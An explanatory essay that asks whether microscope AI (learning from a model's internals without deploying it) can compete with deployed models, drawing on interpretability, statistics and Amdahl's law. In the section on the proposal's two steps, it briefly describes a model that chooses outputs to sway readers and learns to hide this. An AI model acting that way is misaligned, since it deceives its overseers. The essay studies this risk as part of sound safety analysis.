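# Human understanding as a bottleneck: can microscope AI compete with deployed AI?

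## What microscope AI is and what it must compete with

Microscope AI is a proposal for gaining knowledge from advanced machine learning without deploying the resulting systems. Developers train a powerful model on a large body of data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and pass that knowledge to people, who decide what to do with it. The model itself gives no advice and takes no actions. The idea is associated with Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger wrote up Olah's thinking, after long exchanges with him, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). In the comments, Olah credited the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata.

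The proposal appeals to people who fear that a very capable system acting in the world might pursue goals its makers never intended. Its drawback is that people can't use what the model knows until somebody understands it, whereas a competitor who asks a similar model for answers, or puts it to work, doesn't have to wait.

### Weights, activations and interpretability

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in (the pixels of a picture, or text encoded as numbers), layer after layer multiplies and adds them, and numbers come out, such as a probability for each word that might come next. The multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs come close to the right ones, and after that they stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the layers compute from a particular input, so they change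 with every input. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them, so even the developers do not know what most of them do.

Interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a neural network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, which exists only as machine instructions, without the readable code its programmer wrote. The weights correspond to the instructions, and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Researchers can't learn everything a network does by testing inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size, but the weights are a finite description of all of it. The activations aren't labeled, though, and many single neurons respond to several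 unrelated things, so researchers have to break the activations up into "features", patterns that each stand for one thing and that people can understand separately. Olah expects reverse engineering a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of this work. Researchers asked the company's model Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Inside the model, they saw features for Dallas being in Texas, linked to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

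Anthropic also calls its methods an "AI microscope", but it uses them to study the model itself. In microscope AI, people study the model to learn about whatever its training data describe.

### The two steps

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes microscope AI as two steps. First, developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimization. Then they use the same tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and use that understanding to guide human decisions.

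Suppose a model learns to predict from blood tests who will develop a disease. A hospital that deploys it feeds in a patient's results and acts on the score. A research group that uses it as a microscope works out which patterns in the results the model relies on, perhaps finds that the ratio of two proteins matters, and teaches this to doctors. The reasoning behind the microscope approach is that a model can only predict data well by capturing regularities in them, so whoever understands the model also learns about the data. Hubinger quotes Olah's earlier comparison with a telescope: looking through one teaches you something about telescopes, but the remarkable part is what you learn about the stars.

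The check in the first step looks for optimization, which here means searching among possible actions or plans for the one that best achieves some goal. A model that does this might choose its outputs for their effect on the people reading them, and might learn to hide that it does so. Hubinger would have developers halt if they find any such search, but he is not sure the rule makes sense. A model that knows a lot about the world should be able to identify the best move for a person in a given situation, and it is hard to see how it could do that without searching. Even if prediction and optimization do differ in principle, interpretability tools have to detect the difference before the model becomes deceptive. The proposal therefore requires very good interpretability before anyone can use the model to learn about blood proteins.

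### Microscopes, tools, oracles and agents

Olah explains the idea with Google Translate. People ordinarily type in a sentence, and the value lies in the translation they get back. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system. A linguist could study it for years and learn a great deal about how two languages correspond without using it to translate anything.

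An oracle answers questions, and a tool, more broadly, gives information that people act on. Google Translate can be called either. An agent chooses actions and carries them out. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky's way of separating tools from agents. Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then shows a person the result, as Google Maps does with a route, while the agent carries out the action. A driver who follows Google Maps doesn't need to know why the route is faster. Someone who has only microscope AI gets no recommended route and has to learn enough about the traffic to find one.

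Readers of evhub's post disagreed about what distinguishes a microscope from an oracle. One held that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". Another replied that a microscope also needs training on some task, such as guessing the next word of a text, and that it differs in how people use it afterwards. The reply seems right, which is awkward because anyone who owns a microscope also owns a tool, with the same weights on the same computers, and could start using its answers immediately.

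### Where deployment begins

We can rank the uses of a trained model by how much people rely on the model. As that reliance grows, people understand less of what they are relying on.

1. Reading activations: people run inputs through the model, record what happens inside and work out what it has learned.
2. Reading outputs: people use the model's answers, whether or not anyone can say how it arrived at them.
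3. Running internal agents: the developer lets the model carry out tasks within its own organisation, such as writing software or running experiments.
4. Releasing the model: outsiders use its answers or agents, or download the weights.

Microscope AI is limited to reading a model's activations. Any use beyond that is deployment, even if it happens only inside the laboratory. A laboratory that keeps its best model secret but has it write the laboratory's code is deploying it. A study-only strategy is a commitment, by a laboratory or a group of states, to train models and learn from them but never to deploy them.

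The boundary is less clear than the ladder suggests. Segerie, in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), describes microscope AI as a model that people would use "not in inference" (inference is the running of a trained model on inputs) but just by looking inside. But the essay also notes that interpretability experiments almost always start from a set of prompts. They more or less have to, since activations exist only while the model runs. Researchers look at outputs as well. In the Dallas experiment, the change from Austin to Sacramento confirmed the finding. The boundary therefore has to depend on whether people treat an output as evidence about the model's insides or as an answer to rely on, rather than on whether the model runs or anybody sees its output. That is a matter of intention, which is hard to police because a group that runs a thousand patients'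 blood tests through its model to study the activations also ends up with a thousand diagnoses.

Accounts of microscope AI also differ on whether a human must understand the extracted knowledge. In the 2019 account, people may act on it with a human in the loop "or in some automated way". If a program could pull knowledge out of one model and feed it straight into another system, nobody would need to understand it, which would remove the main worry about speed but also much of the human control. Hubinger's stricter 2020 version includes only guiding human decisions, so human understanding remains a bottleneck.

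### Two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger argues that a safety proposal has to compete because doing nothing is also quite safe, in the sense that it causes no catastrophe directly, but it leaves the world where it would have been anyway. If others go on to build dangerous systems, a cautious laboratory that nobody needs has not helped much.

Hubinger divides competitiveness into two parts. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could produce its AI in the proposed way without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, prefers to split it into performance, cost and date; Hubinger's training competitiveness covers both cost and date.

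The first step in building microscope AI, training a predictive model, looks reasonably competitive. Hubinger pointed to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as a sign that powerful predictors would be competitive to train. He left open how much work it would take to extract what they have learned. He counts extraction as part of training, but a developer trains a model once, whereas each new model and each new question about the data requires more extraction.

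Hubinger calls performance "perhaps the biggest question mark" for microscope AI, because it depends on whether better-informed people can replace AI agents. He thinks that depends on the job, and that microscope AI is far better suited to a few important decisions than to physical control or large numbers of decisions.

Gwern is much more pessimistic, even about tool AI, which is a milder restriction than microscope AI. Gwern's essay argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, for two reasons. Agents are better at getting things done, since no person has to approve and execute each step. They also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine and what to compute learns more efficiently than one that takes what it is given. The first disadvantage is greater for microscope AI, which gives up the tool's answers as well as the agent's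 actions. The second affects which model researchers should study. If the most capable systems come from training in which they learn to act, researchers who insist on a pure predictor may end up studying a weaker model than the one their rivals are using.

Olah, the best-known advocate of microscope AI, had read Gwern's essay and mostly agreed with it. According to evhub, he "generally agrees that microscopes are unlikely to be competitive", so he ranked them last in importance and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as checking models for faults before release. He still thought microscopes might work if the field turned away from agents, or if the leading coalition was far enough ahead to do without agents for a while. Olah confirmed in the comments that this was a pretty accurate description of his views. The doubt about competitiveness is therefore as old as the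 first full account of the proposal.

Other researchers seem to have been no more enthusiastic. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) describes the hope that microscope AI could remove the need for agents, because people would learn how a trained system does a difficult task and then do it themselves. A small discussion group rated the 19 entries on Nanda's list, and microscope AI came 17th. Nanda warned readers not to take these off-the-cuff ratings seriously, so they are weak evidence of anything beyond that group's mood.

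### The case against study alone

The worry about competition can be laid out as four premises.

1. All the benefit of microscope AI passes through human understanding.
2. People gain that understanding at a limited rate.
3. Rivals who deploy their models avoid the limit.
4. The resulting gap decides who prevails.

If all four hold, a laboratory or group of states that only studies its models will either lose to one that deploys them or abandon the policy first.

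The first premise follows from the definition once the automated route is excluded, but it is slightly less restrictive than it sounds. People can write what they have learned into ordinary software, and Hubinger suggests that they might use that knowledge to build other, safer systems for the jobs microscope AI cannot do. Those products would run at machine speed, although someone would still have to understand the knowledge first.

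The second premise concerns throughput, the number of usable insights people gain per unit of time for a given amount of labour and computing. Throughput depends on how fast researchers can extract knowledge from the model in a readable form and how fast other people can then learn it. In March 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words, and its method captured just a fraction of the computation. Those hours went into extraction, which better tools could speed up. Such tools would not necessarily help a doctor or an engineer absorb a new idea faster.

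To state the third premise more exactly, suppose study yields *h* insights a year, worth *v* each on average. The study-only party gains *hv* a year. A rival that does the same amount of study and also deploys gains *hv* + *d*, where *d* is the value of all the answers and actions that nobody had to understand. Deployment also brings an expected yearly loss *c* from accidents and misuse, so the rival comes out ahead by *d* − *c*. People who favour microscope AI tend to think *c* could be enormous, and they may be right. But the rival decides by its own estimate of *c*, and much of the actual loss may fall on others, including the study-only party.

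The fourth premise is that the gap leads to defeat, which requires a further assumption about how gains accumulate. If a rival can use its deployed models to build better ones, *d* grows each year and the study-only party falls further behind. If it cannot, the gap may be a steady disadvantage that a rich laboratory or a determined alliance could continue to bear. The argument fails if any premise is false, but the consequences depend on which one. Fast human understanding would make study competitive for everybody, whereas a long lead would help only the party that has it, and only while it lasts.

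## Prediction and explanation as different aims

A model can predict well even if the people who study it learn very little from it. This doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants correct scores, but microscope AI is useful only if somebody can explain what the scores depend on, and why.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, defines predictive modelling as using a model to predict new observations, and explanatory modelling as using one to test causal claims. For example, anyone forecasting the final price of a coin halfway through an eBay auction should use the number of bids so far. Economists who studied 461 coin auctions to explain the prices left that number out because bidders' choices determine both it and the price. If researchers examined the inside of a network trained to forecast auction prices, they would probably find that it uses the number of bids. They would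 have learned something true about auctions, but it wouldn't help a seller get a better price.

### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known account of this split in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), and he took the side of prediction. He pictures nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs, and describes two cultures that study it. Statisticians in the data modelling culture assume a form for what is in the box, for instance that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. They then estimate the weights and treat them as facts about nature. Those in the algorithmic culture treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and test it on data that wasn't used to fit it. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought this had done real damage. Conclusions from a fitted model are about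 the model's mechanism, so they may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly.

In his own experiments, Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from different random weights, and got 32 different solutions. All had about the same error on test data, but each gave a different picture of how the inputs mattered. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. Examining the inside of one such network shows how that network predicts, which may not be how nature works. Large modern networks may be less arbitrary. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained models come to organise information in partly similar ways, although researchers dispute how similar.

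Breiman also thought that accuracy and interpretability conflict. He gave decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, in which many such trees vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In one test, recognising letters of the alphabet, the forest had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the predictor works. That is close to the microscope programme, except that Breiman did not object to using the predictions in the meantime.

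Breiman followed this advice with the records of 155 hepatitis patients, trying to predict from 19 variables who would survive. Logistic regression, a standard medical method that gives each variable a weight, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest 12.3%. To see which variables the forest relied on, he scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rose. Two variables stood out, and they were different from the two that had seemed important in the regression. They were so closely correlated that either one alone provided nearly all the predictive power. A logistic regression using just one of them had an error of 15.7%.

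So studying the forest produced a rule simple enough for a doctor to remember, which predicted better than the regression with all 19 variables but worse than the forest. The numbers are small (1.7 percentage points is fewer than three patients), and Breiman chose the variable using the same patients on whom he tested it. The analysis also doesn't show whether the variable affects survival or is only correlated with something that does. Still, the example fairly illustrates what microscope AI offers, since people learn from the model but predict less well than it does.

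### How a false model can predict better than a true one

It is tempting to think that the better of two predictors must at least be closer to the truth. Shmueli shows why this is wrong. Let *f*(*x*) be the true average outcome for a case with inputs *x*, let *Y* be the outcome that actually occurs, and let *g*(*x*) be the prediction of a model fitted to a sample of data. The expected squared error (E stands for an average over many samples and new cases) then splits into three parts:

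E[(*Y* − *g*(*x*))²] = Var(*Y*) + (E[*g*(*x*)] − *f*(*x*))² + Var(*g*(*x*))

Expected squared prediction error has three parts. The first is noise, the scatter that would remain even if we knew the true relation. The second is squared bias, which measures how far the predictions are off on average. The third is variance, or how much the prediction would vary if we refitted the model to a fresh sample. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove bias, while someone who wants to predict tries to make the total error small and will accept some bias if it reduces the variance by more.

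Suppose carriers of a gene variant have blood pressure 4 points higher on average than non-carriers, and readings within each group have a variance of 100. Researchers measure *n* carriers and *n* non-carriers. The true model predicts, for each new person, the average of that person's group. This prediction has no bias and a variance of 100/*n*. The false model leaves out the gene and predicts the average of all 2*n* people for everyone. Its prediction is off by 2 points on average, too low for carriers and too high for non-carriers, so its squared bias is 4. But it averages twice as many readings, which halves the variance to 50/*n*.

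| Model and sample | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, 5 people per group | 100 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| False model, 5 people per group | 100 | 4 | 10 | 114 |
| True model, 50 people per group | 100 | 0 | 2 | 102 |
| False model, 50 people per group | 100 | 4 | 1 | 105 |

The false model predicts better with five people per group, but the true model overtakes it at thirteen. Researchers who ran the small study, kept the better predictor and examined what it had learned would conclude that the gene has no effect. Shmueli notes that, in general, leaving out real causes can improve predictions when the data are noisy, the samples are small, the omitted effects are weak, or the predictors are strongly correlated.

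The makers of large AI models have enormous amounts of data, so this kind of variance should be less of a problem for them. But more data does not turn an association into a cause. Data from a million auctions would only strengthen the evidence that bids and prices go together. A model that predicts well has captured regularities in its data, but those regularities may involve a proxy for the cause rather than the cause itself.

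### Prediction first, explanation later

People who set out to explain things do not necessarily do better. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that their field has produced intricate theories with little ability to predict what people will do. They blame much of this on overfitting, which happens when a model treats accidents of one sample as real patterns. For example, if a study measures 20 unrelated traits in 50 people, and each trait has a correlation of only 0.1 with some outcome, the fitted equation will on average seem to account for 45% of the variation in that outcome, but it will account for only 2% when applied to new people.

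In the 1990s, small genetics studies linked single gene variants to traits such as anxiety and novelty-seeking, and reported that one variant could account for 3% to 7% of the differences between people. Later studies, which routinely had more than 10,000 participants, found tiny effects or none. The early findings looked like explanations, but routinely testing predictions on new data would have revealed the errors much sooner. Yarkoni and Westfall expect that more attention to prediction now will lead to better explanations in the long run.

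They also raise the possibility that human behaviour may not be orderly enough for any model that people can comprehend. Psychologists would then have to choose between complicated models that predict behaviour and elegant ones that barely do. This would be awkward for microscope AI, because researchers could inspect an excellent predictor for years without finding anything short enough to teach.

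Yarkoni later joined Hofman, Watts and colleagues, who preferred to combine the two aims. In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), they classify research by how far it tries to identify causes and how seriously it tests predictions of outcomes. They want more work that scores high on both, which they call integrative modelling. In such work, an explanation has to predict what will happen when somebody intervenes or conditions change.

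This seems the right standard for anything people extract from a model. If researchers studying a network's internals find signs that the ratio of two blood proteins drives a disease, doctors should be able to predict what happens when they alter the ratio. A study-only strategy allows that experiment, since people would be acting on their own understanding. But the experiment takes as long as any other clinical trial, and until it ends they have only a hypothesis.

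### What counts as understanding

Philosophers of science have tried to say what understanding a phenomenon involves beyond predicting it. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, adopt an account by Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, a chemist who understands gases can tell without calculating that heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside.

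*Technological Understanding* (2025) points out that, for de Regt, a theory's intelligibility depends on the skills and background of the scientists who use it and is not intrinsic to the theory. The same account of a network's internals might therefore be intelligible to a few specialists but not to the doctors it was supposed to help. The definition also allows for findings that people have verified but do not understand, such as a computer-checked proof that nobody can follow.

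Krenn and colleagues give an example of a computed result that led to understanding. Researchers simulating ammonia under high pressure expected a dense packing of ordinary ammonia molecules but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, as though some molecules had passed a hydrogen atom to their neighbours. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acids and bases, and chemists can now apply the idea to matter under high pressure without running a simulation. However, the researchers got the idea from the program's output, without examining how the program worked. A rival who deploys its models can learn this way too, so understanding isn't exclusive to a party that only studies its models.

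### AlphaFold and the folding of proteins

Protein structure prediction challenges the view that useful science needs explanation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists traditionally worked out these shapes with laborious laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography, while computer predictions had only limited success (Jedlička 2026, *Quo Vadis?*). AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. Chemists looking for a drug can search the predicted shape for a pocket where a small molecule might fit. They need the shape to be correct, but they don't need a theory of how the protein folds.

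Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it made its predictions. They regard AlphaFold as such an oracle for proteins, and say that it does not directly provide understanding in de Regt's sense, though it might help people gain that understanding later. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. A theory of folding might let biologists reason about what happens when the temperature or acidity changes, or why a particular mutation makes a protein misfold.

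The network may not contain such a theory. AlphaFold also uses the sequences of related proteins from other species, and amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to mutate together as proteins evolve. Researchers who examined the network might find rules for inferring a protein's shape from these linked mutations. Those rules would be valuable, but they would not explain the forces that fold a chain.

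The larger problem for microscope AI is that most of AlphaFold's value lies in its individual predictions. Each protein has its own shape, and no small set of insights would supply them all. If DeepMind had only studied the network, biologists would have gained whatever principles they could extract and continued determining structures one at a time. Microscope AI would have allowed them to write those principles into software, but whether that software would have matched the network depends on how much accuracy is lost when a network is reduced to an explanation.

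### Does explanation always cost accuracy?

There is a simple argument that requiring a model to be understandable to people must reduce its predictive accuracy. An explanation has to be short enough for people to hold in their heads, so it leaves out detail that the model may be using. A learner without this restriction can use any rule that people can read, as well as rules they can't. Given unlimited data from unchanging conditions, the best readable rule can therefore at most match the accuracy of the best rule overall.

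The loss in accuracy can be large even where the theory is excellent. Meteorologists have long known the equations of fluid motion, and traditional forecasting programs solve them numerically. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained on large amounts of data, such as Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast, often beat these programs without any explicit representation of the equations. Meteorologists already had the kind of understanding that microscope AI is supposed to deliver, but the software they built on it was often less accurate than the trained networks.

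But "always" is too strong. Some processes are simple, and for those the readable rule is also the best one. When data are scarce, simplicity can help by reducing variance, as it did in the blood-pressure example and perhaps for Breiman's hepatitis patients. Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities that every model has to some degree. Hofman, Sharma and Watts likewise call accuracy and interpretability complements rather than substitutes in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017).

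The better objection is that accuracy on past data may not carry over to new conditions. In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox accepted that a black box may be best for something like short-term economic forecasting, where the future resembles the data. But much prediction concerns situations where it doesn't. Cox asked how the epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, would develop in Britain, and what would happen to US cancer rates if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Past data bear on such questions only indirectly, and Cox thought that predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

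An explanation can also expose a predictor that works for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital uses a separate machine to test blood from patients its doctors already suspect are ill, and that machine reads one protein slightly high. A network trained on the hospital's records will learn to treat a high reading as a sign of disease. It will do well on new records from the same hospital and badly at other hospitals. Researchers who discover this can discard the reading, which lowers the network's measured accuracy on the old records but improves its predictions elsewhere.

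So choosing explanation over prediction tends to sacrifice the most predictive accuracy when the process is complicated, data are plentiful and new cases resemble old ones. Deployed models are also most useful in those conditions, which puts a party that forgoes them at a disadvantage. Explanation is most useful when conditions change, but a rival that deploys models can also study them for faults and retrain them when new data arrive.

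### Can physics do without readable theories?

The case for explanation should be strongest in physics, where a few short equations cover so much. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from recurring cycles, Kepler found mathematical laws, and Newton found principles from which such laws follow. Shalyt and colleagues think that AI has been moving in the opposite direction. Early AI programs for physics searched for explicit equations, whereas the most prominent recent successes, including AlphaFold and GraphCast, predict without them.

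They grant that such predictors do better where data are rich. But they argue that the deepest advances in physics often began where data were sparse or physicists had misread them, and that progress came from proposing a new mathematical structure and then testing it. The failure of an explicit theory can also be informative, whereas developers can only retrain a black box that makes a bad prediction.

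In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) worries about AI-produced theories that no human can comprehend. He compares them to a chess engine's moves, which people trust because the engine wins, even though grandmasters cannot always explain them. Scientists can search a theory they understand for errors, extend it by analogy and recognise where it stops working. Jeannot fears that without such theories, people might need AI to explain theories as well as generate them.

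Both papers make a better case for explicit theories than for theories held by humans. An AI system that worked with an explicit theory could check it for errors and apply it to new conditions itself, and whoever deployed the system would get the benefit. The system could also write down its reasoning. Jeannot mentions that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. Mathematicians could read that argument without looking inside the model. When people understand a theory, they can also dispute it and decide for themselves what to do with it. That is a strong reason to want human understanding, but it doesn't speed up the science.

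Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that attempts at human understanding could slow science, because some discoveries might depend on mathematics that AI systems can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. Pierucci and colleagues think that language models may already use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Researchers could then locate such a distinction inside a model and manipulate it, but still be unable to say what it means. Their formal argument shows only that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions, and they leave open whether trained models use any of the indescribable ones. Krenn and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose that a machine has understood something if it can teach it to a human expert. They believe that such teaching should always be possible, even for subjects far beyond what experts now know, but they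 do not estimate how long it would take.

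## Human learning speed as a rate limit

Even if a machine could teach human experts everything it had discovered, they would need time to learn it. A party that only studied its model, without deploying it, might gain little from it for several years, even if the model contained a lot of useful knowledge. How much this delay matters depends on how long the human steps take compared with everything else, and on whether people can identify the important lessons.

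### Five stages from network to benefit

Take the network that predicts a disease from blood tests. Before any patient benefits from studying it, people have to get through five stages.

1. Find: researchers locate a structure inside the network, such as a feature that is active for some patients and not for others.
2. Interpret: they work out what it stands for, perhaps the ratio of two proteins.
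3. Test: they check that the network really uses the ratio, and that the ratio matters in patients.
4. Teach: doctors learn what the ratio means and when not to trust it.
5. Act: doctors change whom they treat, or how.

A rival that deploys the network can skip interpreting and teaching, although it still has to check the scores and treat the patients.

Suppose finding takes 40 weeks, interpreting 25, testing 15, teaching 12 and acting 8, for a total of 100. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below.) Better software then speeds up the finding, interpreting and testing, but doctors learn and act no faster.

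### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use a formula for such cases that goes back to an argument Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes *S* times faster, where

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the example, software can speed up 80 of the 100 weeks, so *p* is 0.8.

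| Speed-up of finding, interpreting and testing | Weeks per insight | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 60 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 |

People account for 20% of the original time, so no speed-up elsewhere can make the process more than five times as fast. The limit is much lower if the part being sped up took little of the original time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI that generates hardware designs. If generating a design takes 20% of the time, making that step 20 times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235.

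In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern used Amdahl's law to explain why companies will want to take people out of automated processes. Gwern writes that eliminating a step that takes 10% of the time raises output by no more than 10%. The limit is slightly higher, about 11%, because the same work then takes 90% of the time and 1/0.9 is about 1.11.

Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make trading more than twice as fast. The gain from removing the overseer grows as the algorithm improves. If the overseer and the algorithm each take one second, removing the overseer doubles the speed. Once the algorithm needs only a tenth of a second, removing the overseer makes decisions 11 times as fast.

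The overseer only has to approve each trade, whereas someone using microscope AI has to understand the strategy behind it. Understanding takes far longer, but people need to do it only once per strategy and can then write the strategy into ordinary software that trades without them. Gwern's example is therefore a better argument against requiring human approval of each trade than against relying on human understanding.

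*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) extends the law to research as a whole. Suppose 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes it almost instantaneous, while the other 10% is a chain of insights, each dependent on understanding the one before. Science then speeds up at most tenfold. Liang thinks this fits a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

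But Liang also accepts that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of the chain in a few days. The tenfold limit applies only if people must have the insights themselves. AI systems also now do more than the routine part. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) note in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in October 2026.

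### Where the law misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that each stage waits for the one before. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real work overlaps, which can shorten the elapsed time even if the total work stays the same. Researchers can look for the next protein ratio while doctors learn about the current one. With a separate team for every stage and very fast software, each insight in the example would still take 20 weeks, but a new one could come out every 12 weeks, because teaching takes that long. Overlap stops raising throughput once the slowest human stage is always busy.

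The law also assumes that more of one thing can't make up for less of another. The economist Benjamin Jones relaxes this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025). In his model, the gains from AI in a field depend on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. A drug company that doesn't understand why its compounds fail might screen many more of them instead. Where that works, lack of understanding is a weak bottleneck, so a party whose only product is understanding is at a disadvantage.

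Some slow stages delay everyone equally. Both parties must wait for a five-year clinical trial, for example, and 12 weeks of teaching adds less than 5% to that delay. Mathematics is at the other extreme, because a program such as Lean can check a formal proof without anyone following it. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI will speed up different disciplines at different rates, depending on how well they can remove bottlenecks in checking results. In medicine, AI might shorten trials by searching health records for suitable patients. As testing gets faster, human learning makes up more of the remaining delay, and a study-only party's disadvantage grows.

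### When findings arrive faster than people learn

Once stages overlap, the number of insights people can absorb in a year matters more than the time each one takes. If tested findings arrive at a rate of *a* per year and people absorb a smaller number, *h*, per year, the backlog grows by *a* − *h* every year. The share of all findings that people understand tends towards *h*/*a*, however much they understood at the start.

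Suppose the researchers in a field understand all 400 of its findings and can absorb 60 new ones a year. New interpretability tools then begin to deliver 1,000 more a year.

| Years | Total findings | Understood | Backlog | Understood share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 460 | 940 | 33% |
| 5 | 5,400 | 700 | 4,700 | 13% |
| 20 | 20,400 | 1,600 | 18,800 | 8% |

The share of findings that researchers understand is falling toward 6%. If they studied the findings in order, they would take another 78 years to reach one that arrived at the end of the fifth year. Heidari and Mohseni also argue qualitatively that if AI output grows faster than people's capacity to absorb it, people will understand a falling share of the findings they have verified.

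Doubling *a* to 2,000 would halve the long-run share without giving anyone more insights. A study-only party would benefit only if the additional findings included better ones to learn. A rival could use any finding that had passed its tests, understood or not, so it could also sell the tested findings in the backlog.

A flood of findings might even reduce *h*. According to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans argue that scientists with too much to read fall back on well-established work, and that new ideas crowd each other out when they arrive too fast. They analysed more than 1.8 billion citations of papers published between 1960 and 2014 in ten large fields, and found that a few papers received far more than their share. That fits their explanation, but citations can be unequal for other reasons, including differences in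 quality.

### How fast people take things in

Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. Brysbaert also cites a review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding.

People may read more slowly when they are trying to learn. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated a speed of 200 words per minute for someone preparing for a multiple-choice test and 138 for someone memorising a text. Carver thought readers switch between distinct speeds like these, but Brysbaert found no evidence for distinct speeds beyond the difference between reading a text and scanning it.

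These reading speeds alone do not explain a backlog. If each of the 1,000 findings came with an 8,000-word report, one person reading at 238 words per minute could read them all in 14 working weeks. The slow part is the other work readers must do, such as working through cases, fitting each finding to what they already know and discovering where it fails.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) give a more general estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist, for example, copies 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters per word. Each character of English carries only about one bit because the preceding letters make it largely predictable, so the typist processes about 10 bits per second.

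Other activities give broadly similar figures. One record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds first. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing about 65 bits, at a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A champion at memorising random binary digits managed about 5 bits per second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

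According to *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates. That exception probably doesn't help microscope AI much, since people must be able to state and defend what they have learned.

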